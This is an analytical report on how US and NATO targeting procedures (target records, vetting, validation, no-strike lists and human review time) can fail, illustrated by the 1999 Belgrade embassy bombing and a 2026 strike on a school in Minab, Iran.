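# Safeguards against intelligence errors in military targeting, and the effect of human review time

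## From intelligence report to strike: the steps and how they fail

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, check that they are allowed to attack it, and match a weapon to it. This depends on intelligence about what a building is, where it stands and who is inside. Armed forces have repeatedly struck embassies, hospitals, shelters, homes and schools because that intelligence was wrong, was out of date or never reached the person deciding. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 28 February 2026 a missile, very probably American, hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children, according to the estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

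A series of checks stands between the first report and the strike. The most detailed public description of them is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that the US army, navy and air force share. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 and has not published the new text, but Bloomberg reporters have read it, and the Los Angeles Times carried their account. Allies use many of the same safeguards under NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), with some national reservations.

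### One warehouse, step by step

In an imaginary case, an imagery analyst sees military trucks loading crates at a warehouse on the edge of a port town and reports a probable ammunition store. To advance in the targeting process, the warehouse needs a target record, the database entry that states what a place is, where it is and why forces may attack it. The authoritative US records are in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that often relies on manual input. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

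Few people can change those records. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), many users can create entries in their own part of MIDB or request a change, but only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, update or delete entries in the controlled part. An analyst who notices the trucks, or who notices five years later that they have gone, may therefore have to persuade someone else to update the database.

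Targeting staff build a target folder around the record. It consists of linked web pages with annotated images, a description of what the building does, exact aimpoints, legal notes and any known concerns about civilians nearby. The folder has to show, for example, that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilian shoppers (Popular Science, *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*). The joint force, meaning the command that is fighting, is mainly responsible for getting this right, even when it borrows analysts from elsewhere. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlights a warning printed in bold in the standards that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

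The next step is target vetting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff make optional. Intelligence agencies outside the command help check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, looking at any new imagery and at disagreements about what the place is. Their conclusions do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs intend vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible mix of civilian and military use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the riskiest cases. An ordinary-looking warehouse might therefore never be vetted.

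In target validation, a board or similar body decides whether attacking the warehouse serves the commander's aims and complies with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may open fire). Military lawyers advise the board, and its members work largely from the folder. If the folder describes an ammunition store, the legal question is easy, but the answer may be wrong if the description is wrong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, argues that a legal review that began from an outdated classification would not have exposed the error.

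Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and embassies that forces may not attack unless they lose their protection. Some places are listed for policy rather than legal reasons, a distinction Germany wanted NATO to make explicit. In the US system, MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike list. Comparing them will catch a contradiction inside the database, but it is not an independent check because it doesn't use a source separate from the one that may contain the error. If nobody has recorded that the warehouse is now a clinic, the clinic may well be missing from the no-strike list too.

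Specialists then match a munition to the building, and certified staff do a collateral damage estimation, the procedure that predicts harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimators concentrate on what surrounds the aimpoint and generally have to trust the folder's identification of the target itself.

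The commander approves a prioritised list of many targets, including the warehouse. Because the folders are long, targeting staff condense each into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The commander therefore has the most authority over the strike but has usually seen less of the evidence than the people who built the folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

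After approval, the warehouse goes into a tasking order and a unit plans the mission. Before the strike, staff should check again whether the target matters and whether its location is accurate. The attackers also need positive identification, the required degree of certainty that what they are about to strike is a lawful military target. What they can see depends on the weapon. A pilot with a targeting camera may notice a queue of people at the warehouse door. A cruise missile has no crew, so its target gets a last look only if someone has arranged for a drone, a satellite or an observer to watch the place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expressly anticipate that intelligence may prove faulty before or during an attack, and they require forces to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

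After a strike, analysts assess the damage from cockpit video, imagery and other reports. Within one or two hours of receiving the information, they issue a first report, usually based on a single source, on whether the weapon hit or missed. A fuller report on whether the target can still function takes four to six hours. Analysts should also report harm to civilians. A "hit" means that the weapon struck its aimpoint, so a strike on the wrong building can still be correctly reported as a hit.

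### Five kinds of error

The warehouse can go wrong in five ways, and they call for different remedies.

- **Wrong location:** the ammunition store exists, but the coordinates in the record belong to another building.
- **Stale record:** the record was once right, but the army has left and a school or clinic has moved in.
- **Mistaken identity:** the crates held tinned food all along, and the trucks belonged to a grocer.
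- **Unknown civilians present:** the store is real, and families whom nobody counted are sheltering in its basement.
- **Correct information that never reached the decision-maker:** someone on the attacker's own side knew the truth, and the person approving the strike did not.

A single strike can involve more than one of these failures. US records still listed the Minab school's building as part of a naval facility. Unnamed people who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database. By that account, the record was out of date and the information needed to correct it was stored elsewhere. More accurate coordinates would not have helped, because the coordinates matched the building the planners meant to hit. Similarly, a recent photograph of the correct building's roof would not show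 a family in the basement.

### Where the clock runs

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, which covers attacks on targets that staff develop and approve ahead of the operation. Dynamic targeting is used when forces find a target too late for the planned cycle, or when a target changes too late, so someone must decide in minutes or hours. The two differ in timing, not in the type of target. The same warehouse would have been a dynamic target if a drone had first spotted the crates this morning, with the trucks about to leave.

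In deliberate targeting, the early work may take years, since regional commands keep target databases in peacetime. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff give a notional timeline of only 72 hours for the last stage, the air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into orders for aircraft. Staff usually work on at least five daily orders at once, assessing yesterday's, carrying out today's, writing tomorrow's and planning the two after that. Haste is one danger, and delay is another, because the longer the gap between validation and attack, the more likely it is that a target building has changed hands.

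Dynamic targeting usually takes place within the current 24-hour execution period and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It includes the same checks, but in less time. Operators obtain positive identification in the "fix" step. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, consult the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and seek approval. They may begin some of this work before the earlier steps are finished. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go from finding a target to engaging it with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the same general standards of diligence apply to dynamic targeting, but acknowledge that staff may know the target in less detail before they attack it.

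The quicker process has the advantage that somebody is watching the site at the time. A dynamic attack is therefore probably less likely than a deliberate one to go wrong because of an outdated record, but more likely to go wrong because of mistaken identity, since the observer has had little time to learn what is normal there.

Some attacks combine deliberate and dynamic targeting. Planners may prepare an attack on an "on-call" target in advance without fixing a time, and crews then carry it out under dynamic procedures. NATO allies also differ on when forces must identify a target. Under Italy's reservation to NATO doctrine, forces must obtain positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting.

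### The duty to verify

The law partly determines how much checking is enough. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven components, starting with constant care to spare civilians and then verification. Constant care applies throughout planning and execution, so the duty continues after a commander signs the target list.

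Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about that person's status. If they doubt whether a normally civilian place, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not. These rules are weak against intelligence errors because a bad record seldom raises any doubt. For example, an officer who reads "naval storage" in the official database has no obvious reason to hesitate.

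Article 52 also defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain the phrase with the example of a building such as a school, which becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position there and may cease to be one once they leave. An analyst's earlier description of the building therefore does not settle whether it is a military objective at the time of a strike.

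Queguiner notes in a Red Cross review article on precautions in attack that the word "feasible" limits the duty. According to Just Security, the limit depends on the operational environment, the time available and the available resources. A platoon commander under fire may have seconds and a pair of binoculars. Staff planning to strike a warehouse that has stood in the same place for twenty years can usually ask for a new satellite picture, and according to Just Security the standard requires at least reasonably current data. The counterargument is that analysts are scarce, which is the reason the Joint Chiefs give for not vetting every target. But a commander who doubles the target list without adding analysts has created part of the shortage, and the word "feasible" does not by itself settle how far the shortage excuses him.

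The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Just Security regards Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The American reading is somewhat more forgiving to the attacker, because a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the obligation. The question is then what a reasonable officer would have checked. Just Security holds that targeting officers, lawyers and commanders share the duty, and rejects the idea that it ends with the agency that supplied the record.

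### Decision support and review time

Software that changes the pace of targeting can change what is "feasible", because that depends on the time available. A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information, including possible targets, for a human who decides. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A program that proposes the warehouse, fills in its target folder and recommends a bomb is still decision support if a person decides whether to strike.

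Much of this software is old. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described targeting automation as "decision support technology", which included database searches, the automatic assembly of target folders and programs that pair weapons with targets. They encouraged commanders to automate where they could, but warned against relying on automation for expertise. In their example, someone who gets weather data from an automatic feed may not know the data's weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and may make a decision on expired information. A feed of target records can fail in the same way.

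Review time is the time a person spends checking one target before approving it. It can be much shorter than the total time since someone first nominated the target. If a validation board meets for two hours to review 60 targets, each gets two minutes on average, even if a target has been in the database for six years. An official who reports that a target took months to develop has therefore not said how long its review took.

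The two quantities can also change independently. If software assembles the warehouse's folder in an hour instead of the week analysts used to need, the total time falls, and the analysts could spend some of the time saved on checking. If the command instead uses that time to put 300 targets before the same board in the same two hours, each target gets 24 seconds. How many errors a reviewer misses at that speed has to be measured, and it depends on the information available as well as the time. A reviewer who has only the faulty record can read it for an hour and find nothing wrong.

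## Target locations and database records

In mid-April 1999, a CIA officer worked out the position of an office building in Belgrade from its street address. Over the next three weeks or so, staff at the CIA, US European Command and the Pentagon reviewed the target, but none of them realised that the building at that position was the Chinese embassy. On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on it. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff by the American count, or 21 by the Chinese count.

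Most of the public detail about the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade comes from two American officials. In June 1999, Pickering, as President Clinton's envoy, gave the Chinese government the official American explanation (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). In July, CIA director George Tenet explained the bombing to a House committee (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). Both men spoke for the government that had dropped the bombs, and China rejected their account.

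### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency with a role in military procurement. It was the only target the CIA picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The CIA usually advised the military on which kinds of target mattered. It did not normally put together target packages with coordinates on its own, and had no procedural guidelines for officers who did.

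The officers knew the address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in the district of New Belgrade, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. They had two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the directorate. One officer therefore used "intersection" and "resection", techniques that the US military teaches for locating distant points on the ground.

Pickering explained the method to his hosts. The officer first found three landmarks on the 1997 map whose addresses the CIA knew: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from these landmarks across Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed that the house numbers where the lines crossed it matched those of the landmarks. The officer used these assumed numbers to estimate the location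 of number 2.

Estimating a building's location from the numbering on parallel streets works only if the streets share the same numbering, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the numbering continues when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade. The real headquarters was about 300 metres from the building the officer chose. Tenet said the technique could give a general location but should never have been used to aim bombs.

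The building the officer located happened to be the Chinese embassy, and a second, unrelated error hid this. China had moved its embassy in 1996 from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade, about four miles away. The 1989 map predated the move, and the 1996 map did not mark the embassy at either site. The 1997 map still placed it in Old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building at the new site. Early press coverage blamed an outdated map. Tenet thought this was unfair, arguing that any city map is out of date the day after publication and that what matters is the database behind it. But the map may have mattered more than he allowed, since a correct label on that building would presumably have stopped the officer at once.

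### What the reviewers looked at

The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings. According to the CIA testimony, nobody in those meetings explained or questioned how the officer had found the location, and the package went out with no warning that the location was uncertain. Later reviewers took the location as fact.

According to FAIR, an American group that monitors the press, a New York Times investigation of April 2000 traced the target nomination to the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division. This small office worked on the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had no experience of targeting or the Balkans. One of its analysts downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where it looked like a more advanced proposal than it was.

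Staff at European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in the database. An analyst from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made the military's maps, had entered the database coordinates. The two sets matched because both came from the same wrong location. Tenet and Pickering called this check circular.

Staff then searched the databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. Every database listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. Pickering admitted that the US had not built its target database and no-strike list independently, so both contained the same outdated address.

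Satellite images were a separate source that might have helped. Analysts looking for sensitive sites nearby saw no flags, seals or other markings of an embassy, but the absence of such markings is weak evidence that a building is a procurement office. According to FAIR, a senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

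In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the Pentagon's second-in-command, told the same House committee that at the last stage of approval, senior officers asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what its loss would do to the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit the damage. They did not normally ask how a target had been located, but he believed they would have asked in this case if the target folder had described the method. Because staff had developed the folder in Washington, it should also have gone to several intelligence agencies. By Pickering's account, nobody outside the Defense Department examined it after European Command submitted it, which was a mistake.

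Many Americans knew where the embassy was. US officials had visited it, its address was in the Belgrade phone book and the diplomatic list, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the address correctly, but nobody had entered that address in a database. A CIA operative whom the agency disciplined later sued under the pseudonym "Mitford", claiming that his boss could have prevented the bombing by asking people who knew the city, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. Tenet conceded that the reviewers should have consulted those who knew, but argued that they had no reason to ask about an embassy they were not trying to hit.

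### The officer who doubted the location

One intelligence officer, whose job did not include targeting, came across the nomination by chance. He remembered information from a separate source, which he had seen a few years earlier, that placed the directorate a block away from the proposed building.

According to the CIA testimony, he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples on Tuesday 4 May and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he obtained information that tended to confirm his suspicion. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training on 6 May, and he did not yet know that the building was on the target list. When he returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned that the strike was due that night.

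He failed to reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday. Another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters, but the staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that it was still a legitimate directorate building. None of this reached a senior manager who could have called off the strike.

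The accounts differ on how long the officer had been worried. Tenet placed his doubts "very late in the process", whereas Pickering said he had them early on. According to the New York Times investigation, he made his first call eight days before the bombing, to a NIMA official who tried to arrange a meeting and then supplied six more pictures of the building. If that is right, there was time to settle the matter. But he had no formal way to put a hold on a target that was not his responsibility, and the concern he raised was less alarming than the truth because he never suspected that the building was an embassy.

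Tenet told the committee that the CIA would not use time pressure or stretched resources as an excuse. The facts support him on the formal reviews, since another week with the same package would have given the reviewers the same coordinates and the same outdated address for the embassy. Time did matter a great deal for the one man with outside knowledge.

### China's rejection and the claim of intent

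Two days after the bombing became known in Beijing, China demanded an official apology, a full investigation, a detailed public report and severe punishment for those responsible. It later heard Pickering's explanation and found it "anything but convincing", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and, in December 1999, $28 million for the damage to the embassy, but neither payment changed China's view.

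China gave its reasons most fully in April 2000, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000). The ministry said that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and appeared on American maps. It said that the directorate was not a secret agency, and that its building was half a kilometre from the embassy and looked completely different. The ministry also found it hard to believe that several people had all neglected their duties and that every level of review had then missed the mistake.

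In October 1999, the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish paper *Politiken* published a joint investigation in which unnamed NATO sources said that the alliance had traced Yugoslav army radio signals to the Chinese embassy and bombed it on purpose. One of them, a flight control officer in Naples, said that NATO had marked the embassy correctly on a map of places to avoid and had then taken it off. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said he knew of "not a single shred of evidence" for the story, and a NATO official also denied it, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*.

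Pickering had already argued that the bombing was not intentional, because Washington needed China's support at the UN Security Council to end the war and so had no sensible reason to bomb its embassy. He also argued that the errors had happened in separate parts of the government, some as early as 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. The first argument is decent evidence against a presidential decision but little evidence against a few officials acting alone. The second is weaker than it looks, because an outdated embassy record from 1997 would not have hindered someone who already wanted to hit the building.

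Most journalists who later investigated the bombing concluded that it was a mistake. The New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of a deliberate attack, though its foreign editor told FAIR that the CIA's explanation was "bizarre" and that Chinese disbelief was understandable. Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) reported that William Arkin, a military analyst, also concluded that someone at the CIA had misread a map. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American air staff and that none of the unnamed officials in the Times article was identifiably European, while most of *The Observer*'s sources were European officers. The Times reporter, Steven Lee Myers, told the Columbia Journalism Review much later that no other journalist had been able to confirm *The Observer*'s claims. *The Observer*'s reporters said in 2019 that they stood by their claims.

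A committee at the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia also examined the embassy bombing, along with four other incidents from the campaign. It recommended against a criminal investigation, and the prosecutor agreed, according to Amnesty International.

A mistake still seems the likelier explanation, but much of the evidence for it comes from the American government. *The Observer*'s source said that the list of places to avoid had the embassy in the right place, while Pickering said that it was in the wrong place. A dated copy of the list would show who was right.

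### Why several checks can miss the same error

The Chinese objection that the levels of review could not all have failed rests on a natural intuition about probability. If three checks each miss 30% of errors, and they fail independently, then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of errors get past all three. A failure at every level would then be surprising.

If half of all errors lie in a source that all three checks use, such as a common database, none of the checks can catch those errors, and all of them get through. The three checks miss 2.7% of the other half, as before. The total share of errors that get through is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.027), or about 51%.

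These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real targeting process, and the point is how much the answer moves when one assumption changes. The same arithmetic can be used to compare remedies:

| Arrangement | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three checks that fail independently | 27 |
| Three checks, with half of all errors in their shared source | about 514 |
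| The same, plus a fourth check on the shared source | about 504 |
| The same three, plus one check that uses a different source | about 154 |

The fourth row assumes that the outside check also misses 30% of errors, independently of the other checks. It still removes 70% of the remaining errors, whereas another reviewer using the same database removes about 2%. Better reviewers would also help little. If each of the three missed only 10% of the errors they could see, about 50% of all errors would still get through.

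In Belgrade, the coordinate check and the search for protected places both relied on databases with wrong entries. The approving officers assumed that someone else had checked the location, so they didn't check it themselves. The failures at successive levels were therefore closer to one repeated failure than to separate coincidences. This refutes the argument that so many failures were too improbable to be accidental, but it doesn't prove that the bombing was an accident.

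A history of accurate targeting can make location errors more likely to go unnoticed. Pickering said that so many earlier locations had been correct that everyone trusted the procedures. Hamre told Congress that this was the only one of more than 900 targets for which staff had identified the wrong building, and that the system had worked for 99.9% of them. That figure was provisional because the Pentagon had not yet established the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage.

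Tenet also claimed that a correct embassy record would have exposed the mistake. He was surely right, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary block of flats, it probably wouldn't have been on the no-strike list. Checking whether the building was the directorate would have exposed the mistake in either case.

### Punishments and reforms

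The CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) reports that by October 1999 the agency's accountability board had finished a preliminary review of the staff its inspector general had identified. The following April, the agency announced that it had fired one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers. The reprimands barred them from raises and promotions for a year, according to Swan's Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (2000). China's foreign ministry said the Americans had told it of eight sanctioned officers, one more than the press counted. CIA director George Tenet praised one official who had raised concerns about the target early on, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*.

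A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats and said it was unjust to blame individuals when a system was at fault. Hamre had made a similar point to the committee before the punishments, saying that people will always make honest mistakes and that the Defense Department is responsible for procedures that let such mistakes through. Tenet had called the error an intelligence failure, but Hamre thought the Defense Department was responsible for where its bombs landed.

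The reforms dealt mainly with embassies and databases. The CIA testimony lists procedures for making critical updates quickly, a requirement that government agencies report whenever a foreign embassy opens or moves, and a plan to ask other governments in future wars where their buildings are. The United States also published new maps of Belgrade that marked diplomatic sites and other protected places.

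The reporting duty was a sensible fix for embassies, because American diplomats visit them and know when they move. It helps much less with other protected places. If a school opens in a disused barracks in a hostile country, there may be no American official nearby to report it.

Hamre suggested a broader remedy, in which target folders could state how the analyst had located the target. The standard of proof would be higher for an office building in a city than for an oil refinery, which anyone can recognise in a picture. He called this one possibility, still under review, and warned against slowing down wartime operations. The safeguard seems to take little time. A reviewer could read "position estimated from house numbers on parallel streets" in a few seconds, and would then have had reason to ask whether that method was reliable, which nobody did.

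The neglect of database work was harder to fix. Tenet told Congress that this work was often the first activity cut when resources were tight, and that staff widely regarded it as unrewarding. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had already approved a secret paper on the problem in March 1999, two months before the bombing. One of his main concerns in it was to keep the databases fit for daily military use instead of updating them when a crisis hit.

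### The databases today

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in *Defense Intelligence* (2020). The report concluded that MIDB could no longer meet the demands on it. MIDB depended on manual updates, could not store everything that forces needed, and could not use machine learning or automation. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, planned only limited software improvements to it while building MARS.

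Hundreds of intelligence and planning systems draw on MIDB, so a correction or an error in one record can reach everyone who uses it. Two commands that look up the same building on different systems may think they have confirmed each other's information when both are reading the same record.

Information can also fail to reach MIDB. Analysts comment on imagery in at least two systems that have historically not been connected to it, people familiar with the systems told Bloomberg. An analyst's comment may therefore not change the target record, as reportedly happened in Minab.

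Records become outdated because they don't update automatically when a building changes. Someone has to look at the place again, recognise the change and get it into the official database, but intelligence staff spend their limited hours on the countries that seem most urgent. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on places that had been a low priority, such as Syria, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official who spoke anonymously. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand.

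Small yearly changes add up. If 2% of the buildings on a list changed use each year and nobody corrected the records, about 18% of the records would be out of date after 10 years and 33% after 20. The 2% is a made-up figure, and the true rate could be much higher in a country at war or during a building boom.

Updating old target records takes a long time, even when it becomes a priority. As relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite pictures and other intelligence. They needed more than a year to refresh the critical information, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg. A war that starts at a few weeks' notice leaves too little time for this, so commanders would have to choose between leaving out targets with old records and trusting reviewers to spot the ones that had changed.

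DIA began developing MARS in 2018 to break this pattern. GAO described plans for MARS to take in far more data automatically, including publicly available information that MIDB does not hold, and to detect anomalies. Users had asked to see how activity at a site varies over time so they could learn what is normal there. Such a feature might show that a supposed naval store fills with people every weekday morning and empties in the afternoon.

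A basic version of the first part of MARS, which covers infrastructure, came out in May 2020. According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, DIA later expected the whole system to be fully working in early 2026, after which it would retire MIDB. DIA missed that date, and according to the Pentagon's revised targeting manual of April 2026, both systems are in use, official targeting data still relies on MIDB, and nobody has yet established a single system that works across all levels of targeting.

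MARS could also create problems. The restrictions on who may change MIDB records slow corrections, but they also limit who can introduce errors. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS, and GAO found it unclear how the agency would check the quality of those changes in good time. An analyst who spots a new school could correct the record much sooner, but a mistake, such as recording a school as a barracks, could also spread much sooner. GAO also warned that the automation technology was immature and that DIA might struggle to validate its algorithms in a way analysts could understand.

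Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public sources such as Google Maps and flag contradictions for a person to examine. Public maps also contain mistakes and may cover closed countries poorly, but they have the advantage of coming from outside the military databases, as the Belgrade phone book did in 1999. That advantage would shrink if MARS absorbed the same public data, because some of the records being checked would then come from the maps used to check them.

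## Vetting, validation and no-strike lists

In 2007, eight years after the Belgrade bombing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff added vetting, the outside check on a target's intelligence, to the description of target development in their manual. Their 2016 instruction on target development has the most detailed public rules, though later editions may have changed some of them.

### How the agencies vote

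Before any agency sees a nomination, staff at the command check that its folder is complete. If it isn't, they return it with detailed comments to whoever nominated the target. A nomination that passes becomes a "candidate target", and the command sends it out in a batch of about 20. Four agencies receive the batch as standard: the CIA; the DIA; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures. The command can invite others with relevant knowledge, but it doesn't need their votes. If the target lies in another command's area, that command votes too.

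Each agency checks nine items in the folder, including the target's location, what it does for the enemy and the sources behind the description. The agency compares these with the intelligence it has produced itself. Nobody may change the folder during the session. The agencies can only vote, in one of four ways:

- "Concur" means that the agency agrees with the description of the target.
- "Concur with comments" means that it agrees but has found minor errors, or has something to add, such as a restriction it wants on any attack.
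- "Nonconcur" means that it disagrees about what the target is, and it has to give its reasons.
- "Abstain" means that it has no expertise on that type of target, or no intelligence with which to check the description, and it has to state this.

If an agency doesn't vote in time, the command can't record an abstention. It has to record that the agency didn't respond, document its attempts to get an answer, and tell the commander or the officer who will validate the target. Without this rule, an overworked agency that never opened the folder would look the same as one that had searched its files and found nothing.

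The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no minimum number of favorable votes for a candidate target, so one that receives a "nonconcur" can still go on to validation with the objection attached to its record.

A vote without objections can also be misleading. Suppose the warehouse in the port town has become a clinic, and the command sends out its old folder for vetting. The NSA has never intercepted anything from the building and the CIA has no source in the town, so both abstain. The NGA concurs because it sees a long roof and a loading yard, which fit the description. The DIA concurs because the description came from its own reporting five years ago. The commander sees two votes in favour and none against, although no agency knows what the building is used for now. Vetting is an independent check only if at least one agency has separate and recent information, and the vote totals don't show whether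 any of them does. In the Belgrade case, two of today's four voters had themselves worked with the wrong location, the CIA directly and the NGA through its predecessor.

Agencies normally have ten working days to vote on a batch of 20 targets. A command can ask for larger batches or shorter deadlines if it explains why. For "expedited" vetting within 48 hours, the Joint Chiefs do not accept the words "operational necessity" as a sufficient explanation. At the normal pace, a plan with 1,000 targets would take about two years to vet if the agencies handled its 50 batches one at a time. A command that prepares a large attack at short notice will therefore probably have to rush vetting or leave some of it out.

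### A check that commanders may skip

Commanders could already skip vetting in 2016, but the Joint Chiefs advised against it, writing that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and that skipping it might significantly increase the commander's risk. The 2018 manual instead advised reserving vetting for risky targets. The April 2026 revision still calls vetting an "optional process", according to the Bloomberg account in the Los Angeles Times. But an updated section advises commands to issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positive identification.

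A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for attacks planned for the opening day of a new campaign. (Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did vet targets before the Iran campaign.)

There are good reasons for the former official's view. Most targets for an opening day come from lists that staff drew up in peacetime. There is usually time to vet these targets, but their records have had years to go out of date. The 2018 criterion, a high risk of mischaracterisation, works poorly for such records because an outdated record rarely looks doubtful. The date of the newest evidence in the folder would be a better test, and anyone can check it.

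The agencies' limited capacity is a fair argument against vetting every target in a long war, but a weaker one against vetting the first day's targets, which are limited in number and which planners know in advance.

### Who validates a target, and for how long

The joint force commander, not the intelligence agencies, is responsible for validating targets, but can delegate this to a general or admiral, usually the head of operations. The legal adviser recommends any restrictions on the attack. A building is officially only a candidate target until the validating officer approves it.

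The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide validation into two stages. The first makes a target valid for planning, and the second makes it valid for engagement, when the command puts it on the prioritised list for an actual operation. The stages are separate because conditions around a target, such as the likely harm to its neighbours, change constantly, and a building that forces can't attack today may still belong in a plan.

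Such a building can go on the restricted target list, with a note of what the restriction is, who imposed it and why, how long it lasts and who can lift it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile phone masts that the enemy uses but US forces also need. Restricted targets are still lawful targets, unlike places on the no-strike list.

If a candidate is found not to be a valid military target, the command removes it from every target list for that plan. The command may then add it to the no-strike list, but the Joint Chiefs do not make this automatic. A board that learns a supposed barracks is a school could therefore reject it as a target but leave it off the no-strike list. Staff must record the rejection in MIDB, where a later planner could find it.

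Validation also expires. Each command has to set a limit on the age of the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence on a target passes that limit, staff must notify the validating officer and remove the target from the list. The target should go through vetting and validation again before it returns.

This is the validation rule that bears most directly on stale records. How well it works depends on the time limit, which the Joint Chiefs leave to each command, and on whether the new intelligence concerns the building's use, as the rule requires, or only shows that the building is still standing. Until the limit runs out, a target needs vetting again only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does, but with a stale record, either nobody has noticed the change or someone noticed it and failed to enter it.

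### Getting a place onto the no-strike list

The no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, cultural and religious sites, and the embassies of countries not in the war. In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council designates these sites. In the US system, a building's protection depends largely on how analysts have classified it, because every record in MIDB carries a code for the type of facility and some codes mark protected types. A building coded as a hospital can go on the no-strike list even if analysts have marked its record as inactive, but a working hospital still coded as a warehouse does not get that protection.

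Staff are supposed to update the no-strike list continuously, and they depend on outsiders for information about many sites. Aid groups therefore send the coordinates of their hospitals and offices to the forces that might attack them, a practice known as humanitarian notification. This requires some trust, because a malicious attacker could use the coordinates to find and strike a hospital.

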